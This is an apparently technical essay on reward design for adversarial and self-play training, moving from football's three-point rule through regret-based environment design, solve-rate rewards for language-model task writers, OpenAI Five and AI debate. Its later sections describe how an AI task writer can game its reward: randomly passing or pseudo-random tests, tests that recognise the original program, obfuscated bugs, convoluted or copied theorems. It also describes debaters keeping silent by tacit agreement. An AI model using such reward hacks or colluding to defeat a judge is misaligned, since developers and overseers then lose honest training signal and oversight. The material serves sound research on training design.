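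The penalty affects a team differently depending on the score. The table shows how much one goal near the end of a match changes a team's payoff on this scale.

| | Two points for a win | Three points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| **Level, then scores** | +1 | +1.33 |
| **Level, then concedes** | −1 | −0.67 |
| **One goal ahead, then concedes** | −1 | −1.33 |
| **One goal behind, then scores** | +1 | +0.67 |

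Under the old rule, a level team should attack only if it is more likely to score than to concede as a result. Under the new rule, it should attack if its chance of scoring is more than half its chance of conceding, as the designers wanted. But a team that is one goal ahead now loses a third more if it concedes, while a second goal at this stage gains it nothing. Suppose a foul would make an equaliser 10 percentage points less likely, but the resulting suspension would lose the team 0.12 on average in later matches. The foul used to gain the team 0.10, which was less than it would lose from the suspension, but now gains it 0.13, which is more.

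Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2005), looked for this effect in Spain, which adopted the rule in 1995. They compared teams' league matches before and after the change, and used the same teams' cup matches as a control because the incentives there had stayed the same. If Spanish football had become rougher for some other reason, the cup should have become rougher too. They found that teams put more effort into attacking but also much more into obstructing their opponents, which they call sabotage. Palacios-Huerta, in *Tras la senda de Galileo* (2019), reports that shots and corners increased, but so did fouls and yellow cards, and the number of goals stayed the same. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Attendance also fell.

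del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, examined red cards, for which the referee sends a player off, in the last Spanish season under the old rule and the first under the new one. They recorded whether the player's team was winning, drawing or losing at the time.

| Red cards per match | 1994–95 | 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|
| **Team losing** | 0.20 | 0.16 |
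| **Match level** | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| **Team winning** | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| **Total** | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The red-card rate for winning teams nearly doubled, while the rate for losing teams fell. Both changes fit the incentives, since a lead had become more valuable and an equaliser less so. When the researchers controlled for the teams, the referee, the timing and the score, they found no significant change in the overall probability of a red card, because the two effects cancelled out. Someone looking only at the total might have concluded that the rule had no effect on foul play. However, the numbers are small. Given the number of matches in each season, the winning teams' rates work out to roughly 27 red cards in the first season and 60 in the second.

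del Corral and colleagues criticise Garicano and Palacios-Huerta for using 1998–99 as their later season. By then FIFA had made a tackle from behind punishable by a red card, which could also have affected fouls and yellow cards. But that rule presumably applied in the cup as well, so the comparison with cup matches should remove most of its effect. A later season also gives teams time to adapt. del Corral and colleagues argue that clubs quickly copy a successful strategy, so one season is enough. Their own study has no control competition, and depends on nothing else important having changed between the two seasons.

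### Why other studies reach different conclusions

Moschini (2010) reports more favourable results for the three-point rule in *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting*. Using 30 years of data from 35 countries, he found that the rule significantly increased the expected number of goals and reduced draws. *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer*, which covers European leagues from 1990 to 1997, also reports fewer draws, but no increase in goals. It explains that teams had more reason to score when level, but other incentives offset this.

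These results conflict less than they seem to. The number of goals depends on both how much more level teams attack and how much more leading teams defend, so it could rise in one league and stay the same in another. *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer* found that teams which had relied on draws changed the most, attacking much more in away matches. In Portugal, favourites scored more after the change, while weaker teams defended more and scored less, according to a study by Guedes and Machado that del Corral and colleagues summarise. A league's average number of goals would then depend on how evenly matched its teams were.

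The studies also differ in sample size. A Spanish season has about 400 matches. If matches average about 2.5 goals and goals arrive more or less at random, comparing two seasons can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.2 goals per match. Moschini's sample was much larger and could reveal a smaller change, so his result is compatible with the finding of no change in Spain. Neither result shows whether teams fouled more to protect a lead.

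The choice of baseline is another difficulty. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* found effects in the expected direction two seasons before a league adopted the rule. The study interprets this as anticipation. If that is right, a comparison with the last season before the change would understate the rule's effect. But the early effects may instead have a different cause. Leagues adopted the rule at different times, which should help a study of many countries separate its effect from worldwide trends.

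Evidence from Germany provides some support for the Spanish findings. According to del Corral and colleagues, Dilger and Geyer compared league and cup matches there and found that winning teams became more defensive and both sides had fewer shots. They also describe a theoretical model by Brocas and Carrillo, in which weaker teams defend early to avoid falling behind, then attack late, when the opponent has little time to reply. The model predicts more defensive play on average. There is good evidence that the rule made leading teams more cautious, at least in Spain and Germany, but less agreement on whether it led to more goals.

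*Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer* (Shepotylo, 2010) raises a different concern, that penalising draws encourages teams to collude. If two teams meet twice in a season and draw both matches, each gets 2 points under either rule. If they instead agree to win one match each, each gets 2 points under the old rule but 3 under the new one. A draw now lowers the teams' combined payoff, so they share an interest in avoiding draws, which they can do by fixing matches as well as by attacking.

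Raising the reward for a win strengthens a team's incentive to protect a lead as much as its incentive to break a tie. If a win is worth *k* points and a draw is worth one, a level team that scores near the end gains *k* − 1 points, and a team that is one goal ahead and concedes near the end loses *k* − 1 points. Teams may still respond more strongly to one incentive than to the other, and this difference may change with *k*, but only measurements can show this.

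Discover Magazine's *Data analysis suggests wins should be worth more in soccer* quotes the researcher Szczecinski, who recommends changing the value of a win in steps. A league might first try four points, then use the results to calculate the next value. His aim is a points system that identifies the best team, but gradual change is sensible for other aims too, because teams' behaviour changes with the rule. On the scale used above, a draw would be worth −0.5 with four points for a win and −0.6 with five, so each additional point adds less to the penalty for drawing.

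### Running a sweep

The designer of a training game can test many sizes of change without waiting a season for each. These tests should include no change, values on both sides of any calculated threshold, and the largest change under consideration. In the debate example with a hard-to-explain flaw, both criticism and silence were equilibria when the penalty was between 0.9 and 1. Testing in steps of 0.25 would include 0.75 and 1 but miss the range between 0.9 and 1. Where behaviour changes suddenly between neighbouring values, as it did in Pong between −0.5 and −0.75, the designer should test more values in that gap before drawing a line across it.

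If other settings also vary, it is hard to tell what caused a change, so the amount of randomness should stay the same throughout. It is also worth repeating part of the sweep with rescaled rewards, as Tampuu and colleagues did, to see whether an effect depends on the strength of the learning signal. Each size needs several training runs from random starting points.

The designer also has to decide whether to train new players for each size of change or keep adjusting the rule for the same players, which is a football league's only option. The choice matters when a rule has two equilibria, as in the debate example, because the outcome can depend on how the players behave at the start. The designer can test this by raising the penalty in steps and then lowering it again. If behaviour at a given penalty depends on whether the penalty was rising or falling, a single run would have been misleading.

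Reward alone is a poor measure of the result, so the designer should decide in advance which behaviours to count. At least one should be the intended behaviour, such as hits per point or correct criticisms per flawed answer. Others should cover what players might do instead. Del Corral and colleagues mention an example from North American ice hockey. To reduce ties, the National Hockey League began awarding a point to teams that lost in overtime. Ties became rarer, but more matches went to overtime. A match decided in overtime now gave the two teams three points in total instead of two, so both had a reason to reach overtime.

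It also helps to separate the counts by situation, as del Corral and colleagues did by score. For a debate, the designer might compare debaters who are ahead with those who are behind, since a penalty for an unclear result affects them differently. An average over both groups could stay the same while the leading debaters stopped criticising and the losing ones stalled less. The sweep can reveal these changes, but it can't show that either side has found its best response. That requires the exploitability tests described later.

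Stalling and refusal to play often barely show up in the results of completed rounds, so they need to be measured separately. A player that never serves doesn't lose the next point, and a debater that concedes at once produces no bad arguments. Useful measures include the time between rounds, the share of rounds that never properly begin, the number of empty turns, and how often players use all the time or words available. The designer should compare these with the rates that random actions alone would produce, then run some tests with the randomness switched off. In Pong, this would have distinguished a player that serves slowly from one that never chooses to serve.

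## Setting the reward of an adversary that writes the learner's tasks

The rules of Pong and football fix what the players have to do, but in a task-writer and solver game, the writer decides what the solver, here called the learner, has to do. The learner earns more by solving more tasks. The writer's reward is harder to get right. The designer wants tasks that the learner can't yet solve reliably but could learn to solve, and a writer that can put almost anything into a task has many ways to earn a reward without writing such tasks.

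### Rewarding failure and rewarding regret

Suppose the writer can choose among three tasks. For each task, the table shows the learner's chance of solving it, the chance that a second, somewhat better solver would solve it, and the writer's average reward under two rules.

| | Learner succeeds | Second solver succeeds | Reward for the learner's failure | Reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
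| **Impossible task** | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Hard but solvable task** | 20% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Easy task** | 90% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The obvious rule rewards the adversary whenever the learner fails. The adversary then gets the most reward by writing impossible tasks. The learner scores zero on these tasks whatever it does, so training has nothing to reinforce.

Regret is the best possible score on a task minus the learner's score. The designer rarely knows the best possible score, so we use the second solver's score here instead. Nobody solves the impossible task, so its regret is zero. The hard task's regret is 0.45 higher than the easy task's.

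*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method called PAIRED that uses this reward. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as a maze whose walls and goal can go anywhere, and the writer fills them in. Both solvers try each maze several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the second solver's best score minus the learner's average score. It trains the writer and the second solver to raise this estimate, and the learner to lower it.

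The experiments compared PAIRED with three other ways of producing environments: random placement, a single writer rewarded when the learner failed, and a population of such writers. Random placement rarely produced structured walls, and the single writer made mazes with unreachable goals. PAIRED's environments became more complex as training went on, and its learners coped better with unfamiliar environments than those trained with the other methods.

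Dennis and colleagues also proved that at equilibrium the learner's largest regret across all tasks is as small as possible. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and rewards within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes. Then if some strategy succeeds on every task where success is possible, the learner's equilibrium strategy does too.

Rewarding the writer for regret can also lead it to set short tasks before long ones. If solvers earn more for finishing quickly, the second solver might score 0.8 on a short task and 0.4 on a long one. While the learner scores 0 on both, the short task has the higher regret, so the writer sets it first and moves on to the long one once the learner can do the short one.

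### When the second solver stops improving

The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, which training may never reach. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) points out this problem. If the second solver stops improving, the regret falls to zero once the learner matches it. For example, if the second solver in the table never gets beyond 20% on the hard task, the regret there is zero, and the writer earns more by setting the easy task.

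Gur and colleagues trained systems to fill in forms and book flights on websites that the writer assembled from 40 kinds of component. In their version, neither solver has a fixed role. The writer earns the better of the two scores minus their average, which is half the gap between them, whichever solver is ahead. Both solvers keep learning, so the score that the weaker one has to catch up with keeps changing.

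This leaves a problem when both solvers fail in the same way. On a shopping site with dozens of buttons and only one that leads to the account page, both collect similar small penalties, so the estimated regret is close to zero even though the task is solvable and worth learning. The researchers added a second term that lowers the writer's reward for complex pages the solvers can't handle and raises it for complex pages they can. With both changes, the learners clearly outperformed those trained with the original PAIRED, and succeeded more than 80% of the time on some unfamiliar sites.

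### When regret cannot fall any further

Learning can stop early even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) explains why with a T-shaped maze. The learner walks down a corridor and has to turn left or right, but it cannot tell from what it sees which side the goal is on. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going to the wrong side earns −1. A solver that knew where the goal was would score 1, while the learner can average at most 0 over the two versions of the maze, so training cannot reduce its average regret below 1.

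The writer can also set ordinary mazes, which pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret on them can't exceed 0.9. At equilibrium the writer therefore alternates between the two T-mazes and never sets an ordinary one, and a learner that is very bad at ordinary mazes doesn't improve at them.

Rescaling the rewards does not solve this. If ordinary mazes gave a reward of 1.1, a learner that always failed them would have a regret of 1.1, and the writer would start setting them. But once the learner solved more than about 9% of them, that regret would fall below 1 and the T-mazes would again have the highest regret.

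Beukman and colleagues instead fix the training procedure, with a method called ReMiDi. It trains to equilibrium as before, then freezes the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the mazes the writer has been using. It removes those mazes from the writer's options and starts a new game with the rest. They proved that each new game preserves the learner's worst-case regret over all tasks and never raises its worst regret on the remaining tasks. In their experiments, ReMiDi kept improving the learner after ordinary regret training had stalled. The full procedure ends only when the writer has used every possible task, which the researchers acknowledge is infeasible, so a developer has to stop early. The learner also has to keep its old behaviour in any new maze for as long as that maze looks like an old one.

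### The solve-rate rule and its hidden target

Language-model self-play usually has no second solver. The learner attempts each task several times, and its solve rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The writer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if every attempt fails. *Absolute Zero* popularised a rule of this kind for coding tasks.

The rule resembles regret because the writer earns the learner's best score on a task minus its average score. If each attempt scores 1 or 0 and at least one succeeds, the best score is 1 and the average is the solve rate, so the writer earns 1 minus the solve rate. If none succeeds, both are 0, and so is the writer's reward. The learner's best attempt therefore serves the same purpose as PAIRED's second solver.

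As written, the rule pays most for the lowest solve rate above zero, which suggests that the writer should make tasks as hard as it can. But the writer controls only the true chance of success, *p*, and the solve rate in a small number of attempts, *G*, varies by luck. If the rule always paid 1 minus the solve rate, the writer would earn 1 − *p* on average. It withholds a payment of 1 whenever all the attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ. The expected reward is therefore

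(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *G*(1 − *p*)ᴳ⁻¹ = 1, which determines the writer's best target. The last two columns show the writer's average reward for a task with a 26% chance of success and for one with a 6% chance.

| Attempts per task | Best target | 26% task | 6% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| **4** | 37% | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| **8** | 26% | 0.65 | 0.33 |
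| **16** | 17% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| **64** | 6% | 0.74 | 0.92 |

A developer might raise the number of attempts from 8 to 64 to measure difficulty more accurately. The reward rule stays the same, but the writer now earns more reward from the 6% task than from the 26% task. Someone who compared the two training runs would find much harder tasks in the run with 64 attempts and no change in the reward code to explain them.

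Some rules are less sensitive to the number of attempts. If the writer earns *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the solve rate, its best target is 50% for any number of attempts above one. More generally, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that with a reward of *s*ᵃ(1 − *s*)ᵇ and many attempts, the best target is near *a*/(*a* + *b*). A designer who wants a target of about 25% could use *s*(1 − *s*)³.

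In the paper, the writer plants bugs in software, and the learner makes eight attempts to repair each. A bug that fails the validity checks earns −1, a valid bug that the learner always or never repairs earns −0.8, and any other earns 1 − 1.8*s*. For valid bugs, this is the common rule multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so the target is still 26%, although the paper puts it at around 20%. The rescaling only changes how the rewards for valid bugs compare with the fixed penalty for an invalid one.

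Repeated attempts are slow, since each attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced them during the writer's training with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a frozen model's internal activations whether a task has the right difficulty. For mathematics and coding, the right difficulty meant one to three successes in eight attempts. The share of the writer's coding tasks in this range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a small learner and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a larger one.

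To save computation on software bugs, Wolf and colleagues used three attempts instead of eight and accepted one or two successes. They describe this as a slightly broader band, but it also raises the target success rate. The chance of one to three successes in eight attempts is highest when a task's true success rate is about 23%, while the chance of one or two in three is highest at 50%. The probe learns from these labels, so a writer that follows it perfectly would produce noticeably easier tasks.

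The probe saves computation, but when the writer trained against a single fixed probe, its tasks collapsed onto one topic. Scoring each task by the lowest of several probes' predictions reduced the collapse and kept most of the gain. The study's main measure is the share of tasks in the band, which doesn't show whether the learner would benefit from them.

### How much the solve rate matters in practice

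Wei and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter model as both the task writer and the learner. The writer receives a real code repository and submits a bug, a script for running the tests, and a change that removes the tests that would expose the bug. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that tests which used to pass now fail and that every altered file contributes to the failure. The learner then receives the removed tests as its specification. Over training, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout, it scored higher than a model trained on problem descriptions written or curated by people.

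The researchers then removed the solve rate from the writer's reward and rewarded it only for valid bugs. The learner did almost as well. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the writer little information about how to write a better bug, and that many solve rates earn similar rewards anyway. The formula above supports the second explanation, since with eight attempts, any success rate between about 16% and 39% earns the writer at least 90% of the maximum reward.

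The writer's instructions for making bugs had a clearer effect. A plain request for bugs led to trivial one-line changes and the weakest learner. Instructions to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and alternating these with instructions to undo past changes from the repository's history worked best. Most of the benefit in this system may therefore come from the prompts, the validity checks and the real code rather than the reward for difficulty.

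### Tasks that earn the maximum and teach nothing

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that the solve-rate rule would fail with a sufficiently capable writer, because it could hold the learner at the target success rate forever with tasks that teach it nothing.

The simplest way is a test that passes at random. If the writer may change the tests, it can add one that ignores the learner's code and passes 26% of the time. Each obvious countermeasure has an answer:

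- If the designer requires tests to give the same result every time, the writer can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted code. Different repairs then pass or fail unpredictably, but each gets a consistent result.
- If the original, correct program has to pass, the writer can make the test recognise that program and let it through.
- If the writer can't touch the tests, it can put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the learner can't find it.

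The learner can't improve its chances in any of these cases, so it may as well do nothing. (The researchers concede that the scrambled program is not strictly a dominant strategy, because the learner could make its own results worse. It has no reason to.)

Such a task also keeps its reward as the learner improves, unlike a useful one. Suppose the writer finds a good bug that the learner repairs 26% of the time, which earns 0.65. If training raises that rate to 60%, the same bug earns only 0.40, while the random test still earns 0.65. The writer therefore loses reward whenever its tasks teach the learner something, and has to keep finding new ones to make up for it.

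A second solver would help here only if the designer compared the two solvers' average scores. Both solvers pass a random test equally often, so their averages don't differ. PAIRED's estimate subtracts the learner's average score from the second solver's best score. With eight attempts each, this again gives the writer a reward of 0.65 for a test with a 26% pass rate.

The other strategy in the appendix needs less freedom, because the writer finds one feature that controls difficulty and adjusts only that. If the learner struggles with long multiplication, the writer can keep adding digits. It can also chain several tasks of the same kind and require the learner to solve them all. If the learner solves each task 70% of the time, a chain of four has a success rate of 24%. When the learner improves to 80%, a chain of six gives 26%, and at 90% a chain of thirteen gives 25%. The success rate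 stays near the writer's target throughout, although the learner only ever sees one kind of task.

These arguments are theoretical, and the paper reports no writer that learned to use random tests. The researchers think that even a superintelligent writer might miss them without information about how its training worked. They still conclude that developers should not want the writer to optimise its reward fully. They recommend basing the writer's tasks on large and varied real data, keeping its behaviour close to the initial instructions, and not relying on self-play without fresh human text to improve a model's natural language.

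These precautions limit how far the writer exploits the rule without changing what the rule rewards, which is reasonable for a short run with a weak writer. In a long run, the designer also needs a way to notice when the writer has started to exploit the rule. The writer's reward won't reveal this, because a random test and an excellent task can earn the same amount.

### Checking that a task is valid

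A good validity check rejects impossible tasks, which can make even a failure-based reward usable. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) trained a model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The question writer starts from a known answer, searches for related facts and composes a question. It earns 1 minus the solve rate, so it earns the full 1 if every attempt fails. But a question counts only if the same model can answer it when given the documents the writer found.

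Accuracy on three sets of general questions averaged 49.5% without the check and 58.5% with it. On four sets that require several steps of reasoning, the averages were 36.7% without it and 38.2% with it.

The check can pass questions that nobody could answer by searching. For example, a writer that has looked up five biographies can generate a question about who was born first. The model can answer it with the five biographies in front of it, but the question doesn't say which five people it means. Lu and colleagues responded by mixing in irrelevant documents not shown to the writer, which makes such a question ambiguous during the check as well. The averages rose to 60.0% and 41.6% with four of these documents, and were 57.8% and 35.9% with seven. On the harder questions, the check with seven, which was the strictest, did slightly worse than no check.

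The check removes questions whose answers the evidence doesn't support, but among the rest, the writer still gets the most reward for questions the learner never answers correctly. The learner learns nothing from these questions, because its training method compares each attempt with the average for that question and every attempt fails. Such questions don't seem to have dominated the runs, since the learner's success rate rose at first and later dipped only slightly, while its accuracy on separate test questions held up.

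The tasks in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) are mathematical optimisation problems, such as planning production at the lowest cost, so standard software can verify that a problem has an optimal solution and find its value. The task writer's reward multiplies three factors: whether the problem is valid, whether the writer's own code finds the optimum, and how much structure the problem has, for instance how many constraints share variables. Because the factors are multiplied, an invalid problem earns nothing.

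The writer can't make the grading random either, because the software computes the correct value. But it computes that value from the writer's mathematical formulation, while the learner sees only a description in words. None of the three factors measures whether the two match, so the writer could still earn a reward when its description leaves out an essential constraint and the learner can find the correct value only by luck. The writer isn't rewarded directly for the learner's failures, although the researchers update the structural target using problems of medium difficulty for the current learner. They report better results than with a reward based on the solve rate. The writer could also learn to add structure that scores well but has no educational value. The structural score discounts duplicated components, which prevents only the simplest form of this.

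### Judging whether a task is worth solving

A valid task of the right difficulty can still be useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this in long runs with Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They gave the learner, a seven-billion-parameter model, 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem the learner had not yet proved, a writer produced a simpler, related one, which the learner tried to prove eight times.

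When the writer's reward depended only on the solve rate, it eventually produced long statements joining many alternatives with "or". These made up over 80% of its output, compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The writer produced more theorems that the learner could sometimes prove, yet the learner made slower progress on the original theorems.

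Bailey and colleagues therefore multiplied the solve-rate reward by the score of a Guide, a frozen copy of the same model that judges whether a new theorem is cleanly stated and relevant to the unsolved one. As a result, a convoluted theorem earns little even at the ideal difficulty. With the Guide, the theorems stayed close to the originals in length and form. The researchers fitted curves to estimate the share of theorems each method would prove once it levelled off, which was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points cautiously, so this gap of 1.6 points is real but modest evidence for the Guide. The version with the Guide was also ahead throughout the actual run.

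Showing the writer an unsolved theorem mattered more. With neither that nor the Guide, self-play did no better than training on the original theorems alone. An untrained writer did better, but the learner soon mastered the writer's limited range of problems.

The Guide removes one kind of useless task because the researchers had recognised it. They read the theorems generated in a long trial run, identified flaws and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark them down. Another domain would need the same work. The Guide also stays fixed while the writer trains against it, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to be trained too before the method could solve the hardest problems.

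Their results show another weakness, which no quality score can fix. A solve-rate reward works only if the learner's attempts vary. One training method made the learner almost deterministic, so it solved each problem either every time or never. Both outcomes gave the writer no reward, and the writer stopped learning, even though the reward rule was the same as in the successful runs. A change to the learner's training can therefore remove the writer's incentive.

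*CompassPlay* tries to reward the writer directly for how useful a task is to the learner. It computes the task's gradient, which describes the direction in which training on the task would move the learner's parameters. It also computes the gradient for a set of reference problems that represent what the designer wants the learner to do well. The writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The solve rate is used only to exclude tasks that the learner always solves or never solves. A randomly graded task should earn little under this rule, because the supposed solution has no particular relation to the reference problems, though the experiments don't test that case.

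In coding self-play with a seven-billion-parameter model, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the writer never saw. Over three runs, average accuracy was 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under the solve-rate rule. The coding gain is more reliable, because the mathematics results varied by almost 3 points between runs. Computing the gradients makes each training step about a third slower. With equal computation, the lead shrank to about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

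The Lean experiments used the proof of an already solved theorem as the reference and showed that theorem to the writer, which learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of the qualifying tasks were near-copies, many with only the names changed, while copying had almost vanished under the solve-rate rule. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how few words the new theorem shares with the old one kept copying below 0.5%. The learner then needed 40% less computation to prove as many theorems as the solve-rate rule had produced by the end of its run, but it finished only 21 theorems ahead (2,031 versus 2,010). Each figure comes from a single run.

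When the writer could see the reference problems and was rewarded for writing tasks that resembled them, copying was its best strategy. Hiding the problems, as in the coding experiment, removes that shortcut without adding a term to the reward. The reward still depends on the reference set, so a skill that none of the 32 problems requires has no direct effect on it.

A designer who proposes a new reward for the writer should also test a much simpler one. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, a single run that trained the model only as a learner reached 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics, so the solve-rate rule had added about 2 points on coding and nothing on mathematics. This result and the small effect that Wei and colleagues measured suggest that the writer's reward for difficulty may hardly matter in runs of a few hundred steps. Training the writer did help in the longer Lean runs,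 even without the Guide, but in those runs the writer also learned to produce convoluted theorems.

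## Choosing between zero-sum rewards and separate rewards

A designer who finds a reversal can make the rewards zero-sum again or give each player a separate reward suited to its job. Zero-sum rewards give the players no reason to go easy on each other, but they can't discourage an outcome that is bad for both. Separate rewards can discourage such an outcome, but they may also give the players a reason to cooperate in ways the designer doesn't want.

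### Restoring zero-sum rewards by subtraction

The quickest way to make a game zero-sum again is to subtract the opponent's reward from each player's own. If a rule gives Alice *a* and Bob *b*, the new rule gives Alice *a* − *b* and Bob *b* − *a*, which always sum to zero.

OpenAI used this method for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions per game. A reward for winning would come only at the end, so OpenAI also rewarded events that players generally consider good, such as collecting gold. It then subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's own (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

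Without the subtraction, the two teams might have earned high rewards by leaving each other alone. Each hero earned 5 points for a win and 0.006 points per unit of gold, so collecting 1,000 gold early in the game was worth more than winning. Both teams can collect gold at the same time, but with the subtraction, a team gains from gold only if it collects more than the enemy.

The reward table gives −0.6 for killing an enemy hero, although this is usually a good move. Berner and colleagues explain that a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the deduction reduces the total. If a kill brings 200 gold and 200 experience, worth 1.6 points together, the deduction leaves the killer with 1 point. The victim also loses 1 point for dying, which the zero-sum subtraction turns into a gain for the killer's team.

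| | Killer | Each of four teammates | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry for the kill** | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Gold and experience** | +1.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
| **Subtracting the enemies' average of −0.2** | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| **Total** | +1.2 | +0.2 | +2.0 |

Even if the kill brought no gold or experience, the team would gain 0.4. Reading such a table row by row can therefore give the wrong sign for an incentive. It is safer to add up all the rewards and penalties that an event triggers for both sides.

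Subtracting the opponents' rewards doesn't make these detailed rewards equivalent to a reward for winning, because players are still rewarded for collecting more gold than their opponents. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledge that its guarantee does not apply. In a small test, players rewarded only for winning also learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but they needed much more practice.

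Whether returning to zero-sum rewards repairs a reversal depends on how the designer does it. In the simplified debate, a penalty of 3 for both players whenever Bob challenged gave him a margin of −1 for challenging a flawed answer. Subtracting the opponent's payoff from each player's own cancels any symmetric penalty *p*, since (*a* − *p*) − (*b* − *p*) = *a* − *b*. It also doubles the original stakes, so Bob's margin becomes 4. Adding 6 to Alice's payoff for every challenge also makes the game zero-sum, but leaves Bob's margin at −1.

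A fee charged only to Bob does not cancel out when one player's reward is subtracted from the other's. With a fee of 3, Bob's margin is 4 − 3 = 1, so he challenges again, but only because the stakes have doubled. With a fee of 5, he would still not challenge.

### Deciding who pays for an unclear result

A penalty shared by both debaters cancels out under a zero-sum rule, so the rule can discourage unclear debates only by taking reward from one debater and giving it to the other. One option is to assign a burden of proof. If the judge can't decide, an amount *d* of reward moves from the debater who proposed the answer to the critic, or from the critic to the proposer.

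The example of the hard-to-explain flaw, on the conditional reading, shows the effect of each option. Suppose sound and empty criticisms both confuse the judge 10% of the time. When the judge isn't confused, a sound criticism raises the critic's chance of winning to 55%, while an empty one lowers it to 45%. The table gives the critic's average payoff from each kind of criticism, compared with 0 for silence. The last two columns show how much a debater who is certain to lose would gain if the debate became unclear.

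| If the debate is unclear | Sound criticism | Empty criticism | Losing proposer's gain | Losing critic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draw** | 0.09 | −0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| **Proposer pays critic 0.5** | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Proposer pays critic 1** | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
| **Critic pays proposer 0.5** | 0.04 | −0.14 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Critic pays proposer 1** | −0.01 | −0.19 | 2 | 0 |
| **Both lose 1** | −0.01 | −0.19 | 0 | 0 |

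Under every zero-sum rule in the table, the last two columns add up to 2, so the designer can move the incentive to confuse the judge from one debater to the other but can't reduce the total. Only the shared penalty reduces the total, and at this size the penalty also stops the sound critic from speaking.

A moderate burden on the proposer has some appeal, since at *d* = 0.5 sound criticism earns more than in a draw and empty criticism still loses, but above 0.9 empty criticism becomes profitable too. Any positive *d* also gives a losing critic more reason to confuse the judge. Critics with no word limit already dominated the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, so giving them a further advantage in that game would have been a poor choice. A burden on the critic has the opposite effect, and above 0.9 it makes sound criticism unprofitable.

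The designer could instead ask the judge who caused the confusion and penalise that debater. If the judge blames the right debater with probability *α*, the one responsible loses (2*α* − 1)*d* on average. At *α* = 60%, a penalty of 1 therefore averages only 0.2, so the designer would need a penalty of 5 to remove a losing debater's incentive to stall. But the critic pointing out the hard-to-explain flaw also causes confusion, and would stop criticising once the average penalty exceeded 0.9. To avoid this, the judge would have to distinguish honest from deliberate confusion, even though it had failed to follow the debate.

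Penalising a debater at random achieves nothing, because the average penalty is zero and the result is equivalent to an ordinary draw. Penalising whoever spoke last is worse, since a losing debater could say something confusing and force the opponent to either risk the penalty by replying or let the statement stand.

### Silence as an agreement

The strongest argument for zero-sum rewards comes from repeated play. When each debater has found a flaw in the other's proposal and both lose 0.5 for an unclear result, they face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each gets 0 if both stay silent and −0.095 if both criticise. If only one criticises, that debater gets 0.04 and the other gets −0.14.

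Suppose the debaters meet again and again, and each stays silent until the other criticises, then criticises in every later round. Breaking the silence gains 0.04 once and loses 0.095 in each round afterwards. With a discount factor of *δ* per round, silence is worth keeping when

0.04 ≤ 0.095*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which holds when *δ* is about 0.30 or more. The debaters therefore need very little patience to keep an agreement that defeats the purpose of the debate.

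| Shared penalty *c* | Gain from breaking the silence | Loss in each later round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.09 | 0 | none is enough |
| **0.1** | 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.81 |
| **0.25** | 0.065 | 0.0475 | 0.58 |
| **0.5** | 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.30 |
| **0.8** | 0.01 | 0.152 | 0.06 |

With no penalty, the game is zero-sum. A debater who always criticises averages at least 0, the payoff from mutual silence, so its opponent cannot use threats to keep it quiet. With a penalty of 0.1, criticism is still clearly worthwhile in a single round, but sufficiently patient debaters can agree to keep quiet.

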